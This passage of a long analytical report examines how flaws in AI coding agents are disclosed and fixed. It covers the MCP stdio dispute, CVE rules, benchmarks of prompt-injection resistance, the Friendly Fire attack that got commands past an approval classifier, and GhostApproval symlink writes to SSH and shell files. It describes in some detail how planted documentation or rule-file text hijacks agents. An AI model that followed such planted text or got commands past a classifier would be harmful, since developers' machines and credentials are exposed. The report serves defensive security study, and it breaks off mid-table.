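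The main parts of these two rules use "must", but someone still has to judge which code is vulnerable and whether it can be used securely. Much can depend on these judgments, as in the case of MCP.

### The dispute over MCP's local servers

MCP's transport for local servers is stdio, short for "standard input and output". The client, usually part of the agent's harness, exchanges messages with the server through the channels every program has for reading input and writing output. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients and servers, start the server by running a command from the application's configuration.

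The security company OX Security published an attack on this design in April 2026. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, Anthropic's SDKs in every supported language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, turn configuration into command execution. An application that lets outsiders influence the configuration thereby lets them run commands. OX found four ways in which this happened:

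- Some AI frameworks let anyone who could reach their web interface enter a server configuration, without logging in.
- Some products restricted the commands, but an attacker could get around the restriction.
- Planted text could lead a coding agent to change its own configuration.
- Public directories of MCP servers could distribute a hostile server. Nine of the 11 directories that OX tried accepted its test entry.

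OX also reported that it had run commands on six production platforms. It put the SDKs' total downloads above 150 million and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. Downloads include repeated and automatic installations, so they are a poor measure of how many people are exposed. According to *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. OX sells tools that detect the pattern and announced new ones alongside the research, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the larger figures.

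OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default." OX reports that Anthropic considered sanitising the input to be the developer's job, declined to change the architecture and did not object to publication.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains the reasoning more fully. Client and server may run with the same privileges, and the SDK does not defend either against the other. A malicious server already has arbitrary code execution because the client ran it, and the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". The policy therefore excludes reports that show only that one side can crash or stall the other, but it covers sandbox escapes and flaws reachable over a network. OX's complaint is slightly different because it concerns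 an outsider who chooses the program before any server exists. But Anthropic's answer depends on the same premise, that whoever supplies the command must be trusted.

OX replied, according to SecurityWeek, that the current implementation puts "the entire burden of security on the downstream developer" and so guarantees vulnerabilities on a large scale. OX wants the SDKs either to start only servers declared in a manifest (a file listing the approved programs) or to run only commands on a permitted list.

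### One design flaw or many careless applications

If the SDK function that starts the server is vulnerable, rule 4.2.13 gives every affected product one shared CVE identifier, and the SDK's maintainers must fix the function. If the function is safe to use but some developers used it carelessly, rule 4.2.14 requires a separate identifier for each of their products.

The second reading fits the rules better, and OX's advice supports it. OX tells developers to keep user input out of the configuration or to let it select only from trusted, preconfigured commands. An application that does so uses the stdio transport securely. Although OX attributes all its findings to "this single root cause", it lists them under separate identifiers, including one for LiteLLM, which routes requests to models, and another for the code editor Windsurf.

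Coding agents are further evidence that the protocol can be used securely. OX names Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but only the attack on Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) needed no user action. The protocol allows an agent to ask the user before accepting a new server, as Cursor began doing after CurXecute, so a person can stop planted text from leading to a command.

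That settles how many identifiers to assign, but a design can satisfy the CVE rules and still invite mistakes. Careful programmers could prevent SQL injection by hand before parameterised queries became common, but many others got it wrong until the safer method was also the easy one. OX's more than 30 accepted disclosures suggest that developers often fail to notice that an MCP setting is a command. A warning in the SDK, or a separate function for user input, would address this without treating every existing use as a vulnerability.

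OX's proposed fixes would help less than it suggests. Upsonic, one of the products OX listed, already allowed only approved commands. OX bypassed that restriction through the arguments of two approved programs, npm and npx, which install and run JavaScript packages. A list of approved commands in the SDK would have the same problem, because MCP servers are arbitrary programs and many start through such tools. A manifest would stop a web form from supplying a command, but a hijacked agent that can edit the manifest could add a server to it.

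The US National Security Agency is closer to OX's position on MCP in general. Its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, argues that MCP's risks call for rework beginning with the protocol's design, rather than isolated patches at individual endpoints. But the risks it lists are agents calling new tools at runtime, accepting one another's output without checks and leaking information between tasks. None of these concerns who supplies the command that starts a local server.

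OX directed its demand at Anthropic, which created MCP. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX made contact. Anthropic can still argue for a change and help write it, but under the project's policy, defects in the specification go to its maintainers, and the project obtains its CVE identifiers through GitHub's CNA.

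### After the library changes

A change to an SDK would take several steps to reach users, although OX claims that a single change to the protocol would "instantly" protect every project downstream. The SDK's maintainers release a new version, then each product's maker adopts it, tests it and releases an update, which users must install unless the product runs on the maker's own servers. Products that their makers have abandoned never receive the fix. Anyone who has copied the SDK's code into a project has to find and change the copy by hand.

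The CVE rules support the first part of this chain, in which word of a flaw reaches the library's maintainers. If a vendor that is a CNA discovers a flaw in a library it uses, and the library's supplier is also a CNA, the vendor must notify the supplier and let it assign the identifier first. Any CNA that is not the supplier should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier. The rules do not require maintainers to find and warn the makers of every product that includes their code, which would be impossible for a popular open-source library. Those makers have to watch for new records and compare them with what they ship.

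When someone reports a flaw in one of MCP's official SDKs, its maintainers check whether the others are affected, so that the fixes and advisories can appear together. A report about the Python SDK can therefore lead to a fix in the TypeScript SDK. This coordination doesn't extend beyond the MCP project, so a product like Windsurf has to follow the advisories itself.

The replies to OX show how easily responsibility can shift from a project to those that depend on it. LangChain told OX that the author of each application must validate input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, said it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability because the MCP specification calls for starting a program. Anthropic defended the design. Each reply is reasonable from the respondent's position, but together they leave input validation to application developers, who are the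 most numerous group and probably know the least about MCP's internals.

OX therefore reported the flaw project by project. Of the ten products on its list, it marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, Upsonic as "warning", and the other six as only "reported". The list gives the same identifier, CVE-2026-33224, to Bisheng and to a product called Jaaz, which is probably a misprint, since Bisheng is patched and Jaaz is not. SecurityWeek reports that more than ten high or critical vulnerabilities were patched, which doesn't match the list unless that count includes fixes that received no identifier. Disclosing the flaw to one project did not fix it in the others, so LiteLLM's users were protected while Jaaz remained unpatched.

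A coordinator with a wide scope could take over some of that repeated work, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, has said it wants to work on the problem. The Alliance announced in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a press release of 29 April, that the CVE Program had made it a CNA. It describes its initial scope as vulnerabilities in its own software tools, so it cannot assign an identifier for OpenClaw, LangChain or somebody else's MCP server. Its CSAI Foundation, which works on AI security, is organising projects with existing CNAs on how to coordinate vulnerabilities specific to agents.

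AgentLens takes published reports of flaws in other agents and checks whether the agent it is testing has the same weaknesses. A maintainer can do this before a release, but an attacker can also do it using the same reports. Once one agent's flaw is public, the makers of similar agents have a reason to check their own code, even if nobody has reported anything to them.

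## Why a repair in the model weights is different

A model's tendency to follow planted text comes from its weights, so makers of coding agents cannot repair it the way they repair a mistake in their code. They can train the model to follow such text less often or have other models watch for it, and both methods have improved a great deal since 2025. But these methods only make attacks succeed less often, whereas a correct code check stops an attack every time.

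### Training, priorities and classifiers

The most direct method is to train the model on attacks. A developer uses a tool to write injections, keeps the ones that work, and retrains the model, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following them. *GPT-Red*, a July 2026 post by OpenAI, describes an attacking model that the company trained for this purpose through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI wrote that existing ways of finding attacks did not scale, and that its latest models already scored too well on the usual robustness tests for the tests to be informative.

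Training on more attacks does not always give a more resistant model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested both versions against three attacks that were not in either collection. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

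The test was small and deliberately hard, with only 40 tasks, all of which simple attacks had already broken on the original model. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think an attack tool tends to reuse one successful trick in new wording, so thousands of examples may teach a model to resist only a few techniques. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

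A second method teaches the model which sources of instructions take priority. During training, the developer shows the model conversations where the sources conflict and rewards it for following the one with higher priority. In a coding agent, the vendor's and the user's instructions should outrank anything in a tool's output. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that OpenAI reported 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Sol against direct attacks on the priority order and 97.13% against indirect injection. If both figures count failures in the same way, indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often. The exact ratio deserves little weight because Cross's article is a secondary source for OpenAI's own measurements.

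Priorities also depend on correct labels. If the harness labels an instruction file as the user's, a model that applies the priority order perfectly may still follow a line that a stranger wrote in that file. And a user who asks an agent to set up a project by following its README has told the agent to take instructions from a low-priority source. A ranking doesn't determine which of the README's instructions the user would have wanted.

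A classifier is a second model that looks for problems, and adding one leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report that the company published with the model in July, describes two. "Probes" inspect each tool result before the main model acts on it and flag text that resembles an injected instruction. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that replaces most approval prompts, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

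A classifier scores each item, and the harness blocks items that score above a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. In the PIPETTE experiments, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one attack than PIPETTE did, but it discarded each flagged document, including the information the agent needed. The agent completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

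None of these methods gives the developer a version in which the flaw is known to be absent, because tests cover only a sample of the possible wordings. Even for one fixed source of attacks, showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failed attacks, and that result would not apply to a new type of attack. This is a practical reason for the CVE rule that bypassing an inherently imperfect defence should not count as a vulnerability, and for NVIDIA's objection to identifiers for models.

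### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate, measured against an attacker who combined several known techniques, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Simple probability shows why. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning the result of one does not affect the chances of another, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

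1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ten attempts give about 10%, and 459 give 99%. If the developer retrains the model and cuts p to 0.001, the chance of a success within 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts is back at 63%.

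A correct code check makes p zero for the route it covers, so the formula gives zero for any n. Cursor's repaired check on MCP entries will show an approval prompt for a changed entry however many times an attacker tries. If a check is faulty, an attacker who finds the right input can expect it to work nearly every time, which is why Novee called its Gemini CLI exploit deterministic. That input stops working when the vendor corrects the code.

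Vendors are also trying to get this certainty without judging the wording of the text. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft developed a system called FIDES, which uses information flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. Information flow control means tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting what it may influence. The software around the model enforces these restrictions, so the protection does not depend on the model's success rate.

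### Attacks on Cursor and Copilot in 2025

The AIShellJack study of September 2025 measured how often coding agents ran commands that a stranger had planted. Liu and colleagues wrote 314 payloads based on 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They hid each payload in a file of coding rules, loaded that file with one of five real projects, and asked the agent to improve the project's code. Both editors ran commands without approval prompts. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if the command did not achieve it. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring 99.1% of the time.

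Cursor, choosing its own model, ran the planted commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
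| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives 73.9% elsewhere for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor. Gemini was the easier model to attack in Cursor and the harder one in Copilot. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a figure for a model alone does not reliably predict the rate in a product.

Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, so 41.1% is the share of payloads that worked on the first try. It does not show how often any single payload would work if an attacker repeated it. In a smaller test on Cursor, 15 of 20 payloads worked as originally presented, but at most one worked after the researchers removed the wording that made the command look like a required step. The payloads did not otherwise use the disguises a determined attacker might, and the models date from the first half of 2025.

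### Injection resistance in 2026

Newer models do much better on the published tests, although the tests differ from AIShellJack and from each other. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, including coding, and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Opus 4.8, the previous version, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%.

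Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so a newer model is not always much more resistant. Two other GPT-5.6 variants did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. If anything, this puts Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, but the company still selected and ran the test.

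For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios:

| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
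| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

The overall rate fell by more than 90% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Shade had practised these scenarios on an earlier set of models and did not learn from attacking Opus 5. If that set included Opus 4.8, the comparison overstates the improvement. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might also exceed 0.56%. The small numbers are noisy too. In the Mythos 5 row, attacks broke more scenarios with the probes on than with them off.

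Academic and independent tests give a wider range of attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, but they could see the full conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by automatic checks. Its lowest figure, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit cut short, so it isn't evidence of resistance.

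Gray Swan's own Frontier Hazard Tracker shows an even larger gap between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It is independent of any single developer but has business with several, including Anthropic, which uses its attack tool, and Nvidia, with which it develops benchmarks.

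The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would find none about one time in 20.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, writes that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and that none of the 720 runs was a successful attack. Security researcher Johann Rehberger soon tried a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample, without asking the model for anything that looked harmful. The two results are compatible because the test did not include Rehberger's attack.

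### Where the independence assumption fails

The table below checks the formula against these tests by comparing the measured success rate over repeated attempts with the rate calculated from the measured single-attempt rate, assuming attempts are independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

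| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the error is largest where there were many attempts. (The last measurement matches the 63% in the 1% example only by coincidence.) This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks never work in half of all scenarios and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario have only a 43% chance of at least one success. Using an average rate in the formula always overstates the result when the rates vary like this.

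The Shade results show the same clustering. If every attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke 13. Most users therefore face less risk than the 0.56% average suggests, but users whose situation resembles one of the 13 face more.

An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *IterInject* (2026) tested an attacker that rewrites the injection after each failed attempt, and found that success rose from near zero to between 33% and 90%, depending on the model. On Qwen3.5-27B, the original injection never produced a directly harmful action, while the full method did so for 69% of targets after an average of fewer than three rewrites. With p = 0, the formula would have predicted no success after any number of attempts, but the attacker's rewrites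 changed p.

Attempts on different victims are not independent either. A text that fools a model in one developer's project is more likely to fool the same model in the next. An attacker can also test texts on their own copy of Claude Code or Codex and publish only one that works, so victims may face a single attempt with a high chance of success. Anthropic points out that real attackers often don't know how their target is set up and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Testing privately avoids much of that risk, at least for a product anyone can buy.

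### One attack on four models

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the rush to use AI agents for security work, demonstrated an attack they called Friendly Fire. They changed a copy of an open-source library so that its documentation presented a hostile program as a routine part of the project. They then asked Claude Code or Codex, running in a mode where a classifier approves commands that look safe, to test the library's security. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, both agents ran the program on the developer's machine without asking for approval.

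Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed that the hostile program did not match its supposed origin and ran it anyway. The researchers report repeating the attack successfully many times but give no count, so its success rate is unknown. Still, it worked on Sonnet 5 even though that model had the best result of any in Anthropic's coding test, where only 0.31% of attempts succeeded. A low rate in one test therefore offers limited reassurance about other attacks.

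The transfer between developers fits the results of the public competition. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the strongest model first and expect it to work on others.

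Friendly Fire also shows that two models can make the same mistake when they read the same misleading evidence. If the main model and a classifier each let through one attack in ten, together they let through one in 100 only if they fail independently. Anthropic describes its probes and its action classifier as layers that an attack must defeat independently. In the demonstration, however, text that made the program look routine to the main model was also enough to get the command past the classifier.

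The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) notes that there was no patch to wait for and no range of vulnerable versions. The versions Milanov and Khlaaf listed were only the ones they had tested. Anthropic had released three patches in six months for hostile configuration files, but those patches did not apply to Friendly Fire, which used ordinary documentation. The Hacker News also described the exposure as limited because users had to switch on the autonomous modes, but Heaton reports that auto mode became Claude Code's default in mid-August.

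The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix the flaw in the model itself, because models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against letting any agent that can run code read untrusted data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agrees that developers cannot fix the problem through training, but he does not think this rules out using AI for defensive security. He blames a common design in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it.

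Mahammadli's diagnosis explains the result better. The attack needed the agent to run an unfamiliar program directly on a machine that mattered, and a harness could refuse to do that regardless of what was in the documentation. Milanov and Khlaaf reply that sandboxes have had vulnerabilities too, and cite two in Claude Code's sandbox. But those flaws had CVE identifiers, and a vendor can correct a sandbox in a way that it cannot correct a model's judgment. The researchers' argument that tired users accept approval prompts without reading them is stronger. Their claim that no model update can help is broader than a test of four models can support. Anthropic released Opus 5 about two weeks later, and the demonstration did not include it.

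### What a better model can do that code cannot

A lower success rate reduces harm even though it doesn't remove the flaw. Suppose 1,000 agents each read the same planted text once. The expected number of hijacked agents is about 70 at the Shade rate for Opus 4.8 and about six at the rate for Opus 5. Averaged over many such texts, these numbers hold even if the attempts with any one text tend to succeed or fail together. Better training can therefore make the attack much less profitable for an attacker who plants text widely and hopes for a few victims.

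A model update can also reach users faster than a patch. When a vendor replaces a model on its own servers with one that resists an attack better, every agent that uses it gets the new model with its next request, even if the agent's makers have never heard of the attack. A fix in LangChain, by contrast, had to pass from the library to each product and then to each user.

The advantage is smaller for models that people download. Someone who runs a copy of Kimi or Nemotron on their own machine keeps the old weights until they replace them. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, as saying that such models need to behave reasonably by default, because the people who host them may add no other protection. When a vendor makes an update on its own servers, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether it retrained the model, adjusted a classifier or blocked one phrase. Milanov and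 Khlaaf list unannounced changes by Anthropic or OpenAI as one reason their attack might not always reproduce.

Code checks can judge an action only by properties that somebody has written into a rule. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing their payloads so that Cursor would write the hostile command into a source file instead of running it in the terminal. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained the planted pattern. Editing source files is what the agent is for, and the command would run later, when the developer started the program. A sandbox could limit the damage on the developer's machine, but not after the code had reached a customer's server.

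The planted request for a weaker password check is even harder to catch, because the finished code contains no hostile command for a scanner to find. PIPETTE targets attacks like this one by training the model to check whether each action serves the user's request, although the model will sometimes make mistakes.

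## When the vendor says the behaviour is intended

A vendor fixes its harness only after it agrees that the harness did something wrong. If the vendor and the researcher haven't agreed on a security boundary, the vendor can accept every technical detail of a report and still close it without changing any code. The dispute is then about what the product promised its users. Several vendors of coding agents have closed reports this way since 2025. In one case, three companies fixed a flaw that Anthropic did not consider a vulnerability, although its product behaved in much the same way.

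### The trusted-folder argument

Anthropic has stated the vendors' argument most clearly. It depends on Claude Code's trust dialog and has three steps:

1. The user chose to trust the folder before the session began.
2. That trust lets the agent act on the folder's contents, and the user separately approved each action that needed approval.
3. An attacker who succeeds under these conditions has used only permissions that the user gave, and so has crossed no security boundary.

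The argument has a sound basis in ordinary software development, where a developer who downloads and builds a hostile project runs the attacker's code even without an AI tool. For this reason, *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight coding agents by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, calls an attacker who controls the project folder a relatively strong adversary. A vendor that promised to keep developers safe inside a hostile folder would also have to protect them from the project's build scripts and tests.

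The argument also explains most of Anthropic's decisions. The company accepted Donenfeld and Vanunu's findings that Claude Code started a project's MCP server, or sent out an API key, before the user had answered the trust dialog. It also fixed CVE-2026-25724, another flaw involving symbolic links. Users could list files that Claude Code must not read, but according to *The Symlink Whisperer* (2026), versions before 2.1.7 checked only a link's name against that list, not the file it pointed to, so the agent could read a forbidden file. In these cases Claude Code acted before the user had agreed to anything, or against an explicit instruction.

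Anthropic was less accommodating of reports about what happens after the user accepts the trust dialog. When a project's hook ran a command immediately after acceptance, the company rewrote the dialog's warning but didn't change the hook mechanism. The outcome of such a report therefore depends on what the user consented to.

### One flaw, six vendors

In February 2026 Maor Dokhanian, a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz, found that he could attack AI coding assistants with a symbolic link, he told IT Brew. Wiz then tested six products and found variations of the flaw in all of them.

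Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July, describes a project in which an apparent settings file is a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in to the developer's machine. The README includes an instruction to add a line to the settings. When the developer asks the agent to set up the project, the agent follows the link and adds the attacker's line to the sensitive file. The attacker may then be able to log in without a password. If the link leads to the shell's startup script, the attacker's line runs as a command the next time the developer opens a terminal.

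The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) notes that the login attack works only if the machine runs a remote-login service that the attacker can reach. It reports no sign that anyone had used either version in a real attack.

Wiz reported the flaw to each vendor between 12 February and 5 March. By the time it published, the results were as follows:

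| Product | What the user saw | Rating given by Wiz | CVE | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | High | CVE-2026-12958 | Fix on 27 May, in language server 1.69.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Critical | Pending | Fix on 22 May |
| Cursor | A proposed change with the link's name | Critical | CVE-2026-50549 | Fix in version 3.0 |
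| Augment | Nothing | Critical | None | Acknowledgement, no fix |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Critical | None | Acknowledgement on 23 June, no fix |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Disputed | None | Rejection; later versions show a warning |

The ratings do not closely match the danger to the user. Amazon Q changed the file before the user could object but got a lower rating than Antigravity, which asked first and named the wrong file. Cursor's identifier also covers the symbolic-link flaw Cato Networks found, so two teams' discoveries share a single record. Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June, but that is when Cursor published the CVE, and Cato Networks says version 3.0 came out on 2 April.

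Windsurf wrote each change to disk before showing the accept and reject buttons, so rejecting a change only undid it. In Wiz's test, the attacker's key was already in the login file when the buttons appeared, and it would have stayed there until the user rejected the change. Cursor had made the same mistake with its agent's suggested edits in 2025. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took almost four months to acknowledge Wiz's report.

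Augment never asked the user for approval. In one test, its agent followed a link to a file of dummy cloud credentials outside the project, read it and reported in the chat that the project contained a key. In another, the model's output identified the supposed settings file as a shell configuration file, but the agent still wrote the malicious line to it.

Neither Augment nor Cognition argued that this behaviour was intended. The trusted-folder argument would not have helped them much, because it relies partly on the user approving each action, and in both products the agent wrote the file before the user could approve it.

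Wiz writes that "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of six had done so when it published. Wiz also sells a product that detects the attack. Still, three companies with different products independently decided that the user's click did not make the write acceptable.

### What the user had approved

Anthropic answered one day after Wiz reported the flaw. It said the scenario "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model" because the user had confirmed trust in the directory and then accepted a permission prompt. It closed the report as "Informative", a label that bug bounty programs use for reports that need no fix.

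Trust in a folder does not obviously cover files outside it. Anthropic had already repaired a path check, CVE-2025-54794, that let the agent into a neighbouring folder, so it does defend the folder's boundary. The link in GhostApproval also leads outside the folder, so Anthropic's case depends on the second confirmation, the approval of the edit.

That prompt was a request to edit "project_settings.json". Wiz found that the model's reasoning had already identified the file as a link to something else, but the prompt left this out, so the agent changed a different file from the one the user had agreed to change. Wiz classes this as misrepresentation of critical information in the user interface (CWE-451), as well as the older mistake of following a link without checking it (CWE-61). A vendor can fix either one alone. The harness could show the true destination and still write there if the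 user agrees, or it could refuse to write through links that point outside the project, whatever the prompt shows.

The behaviour would also surprise most users, which matters under the CVE rules on defaults. A developer who approves a change to a project's settings has no reason to expect a change to the list of people who can log in. A prompt that names a file implies that the named file is the one the agent will change. Anthropic never put that implication in writing, but a CNA could reasonably treat it as an implicit security policy.

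A very careful user might have caught the attack by listing the project's files in a terminal, which would have revealed the link, or by reading the proposed line and wondering why a settings file needed a login key. This is the best point in Anthropic's favour, because a person who approves edits without reading them will eventually approve a harmful one, however accurate the prompt. But an approval prompt is supposed to show the user what is about to happen, and it creates false confidence if developers have to inspect the file separately to find out which file the edit will change.

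Neither side disputed that code could solve the problem. The harness only has to resolve the link before it displays the prompt, and Claude Code now does this. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* dates this change to around the time Wiz published its findings. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had shipped much earlier, in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, as hardening that followed an internal review.

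These accounts are hard to reconcile, because Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, and that version should already have had the warning. Either the warning missed the case that Wiz tested, or Wiz and Anthropic were looking at different parts of the product. A Korean news report of 17 November, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), gives some support to the second explanation. In it, a security researcher claims that Claude Code's VS Code extension still hides a link's destination in version 2.1.322, and that Anthropic strengthened only the command-line version. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informative too.

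If the researcher is right, two users of Claude Code who receive the same hostile project will see different prompts. If Anthropic had accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, someone would probably have checked every interface for the same weakness, because the advisory would have to name the affected products. Hardening carries no such expectation, so Anthropic can add it to one interface and leave it out of another without explaining why.

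Other vendors have also changed their agents without accepting that the original behaviour was a vulnerability. In May 2026 the AI security company Adversa AI demonstrated an attack called SymJack, which used links to make an agent install a hostile MCP server. OffSeq's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* reports that some vendors responded by showing link destinations before approval, but it describes the attack as abusing the interaction model and the user's trust rather than a vulnerability in the agents. Developers with an updated agent get the same protection whether or not the behaviour is called a vulnerability.

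### Three CVE records withdrawn after a dispute

No one assigned Claude Code a CVE identifier for GhostApproval. In three other cases, a CNA assigned identifiers over Anthropic's objections and later withdrew them.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct Claude Code's source code. The company Phoenix Security examined the code that evening with its own analysis tools and several AI models. Its *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* describes three places where Claude Code built a shell command out of text from elsewhere and ran it without removing characters with special meaning to the shell.

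The CNA was VulnCheck, another security company. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, lists VulnCheck as the source of the record. VulnCheck published all three records on 6 April and rejected them on 29 May.

| Identifier | Source of the text in the shell command | Anthropic's answer to Phoenix | VulnCheck's reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
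| CVE-2026-35020 | An environment variable that names the user's terminal program | Whoever controls the variable can already run code | Control of environment variables is functionally equivalent to code execution |
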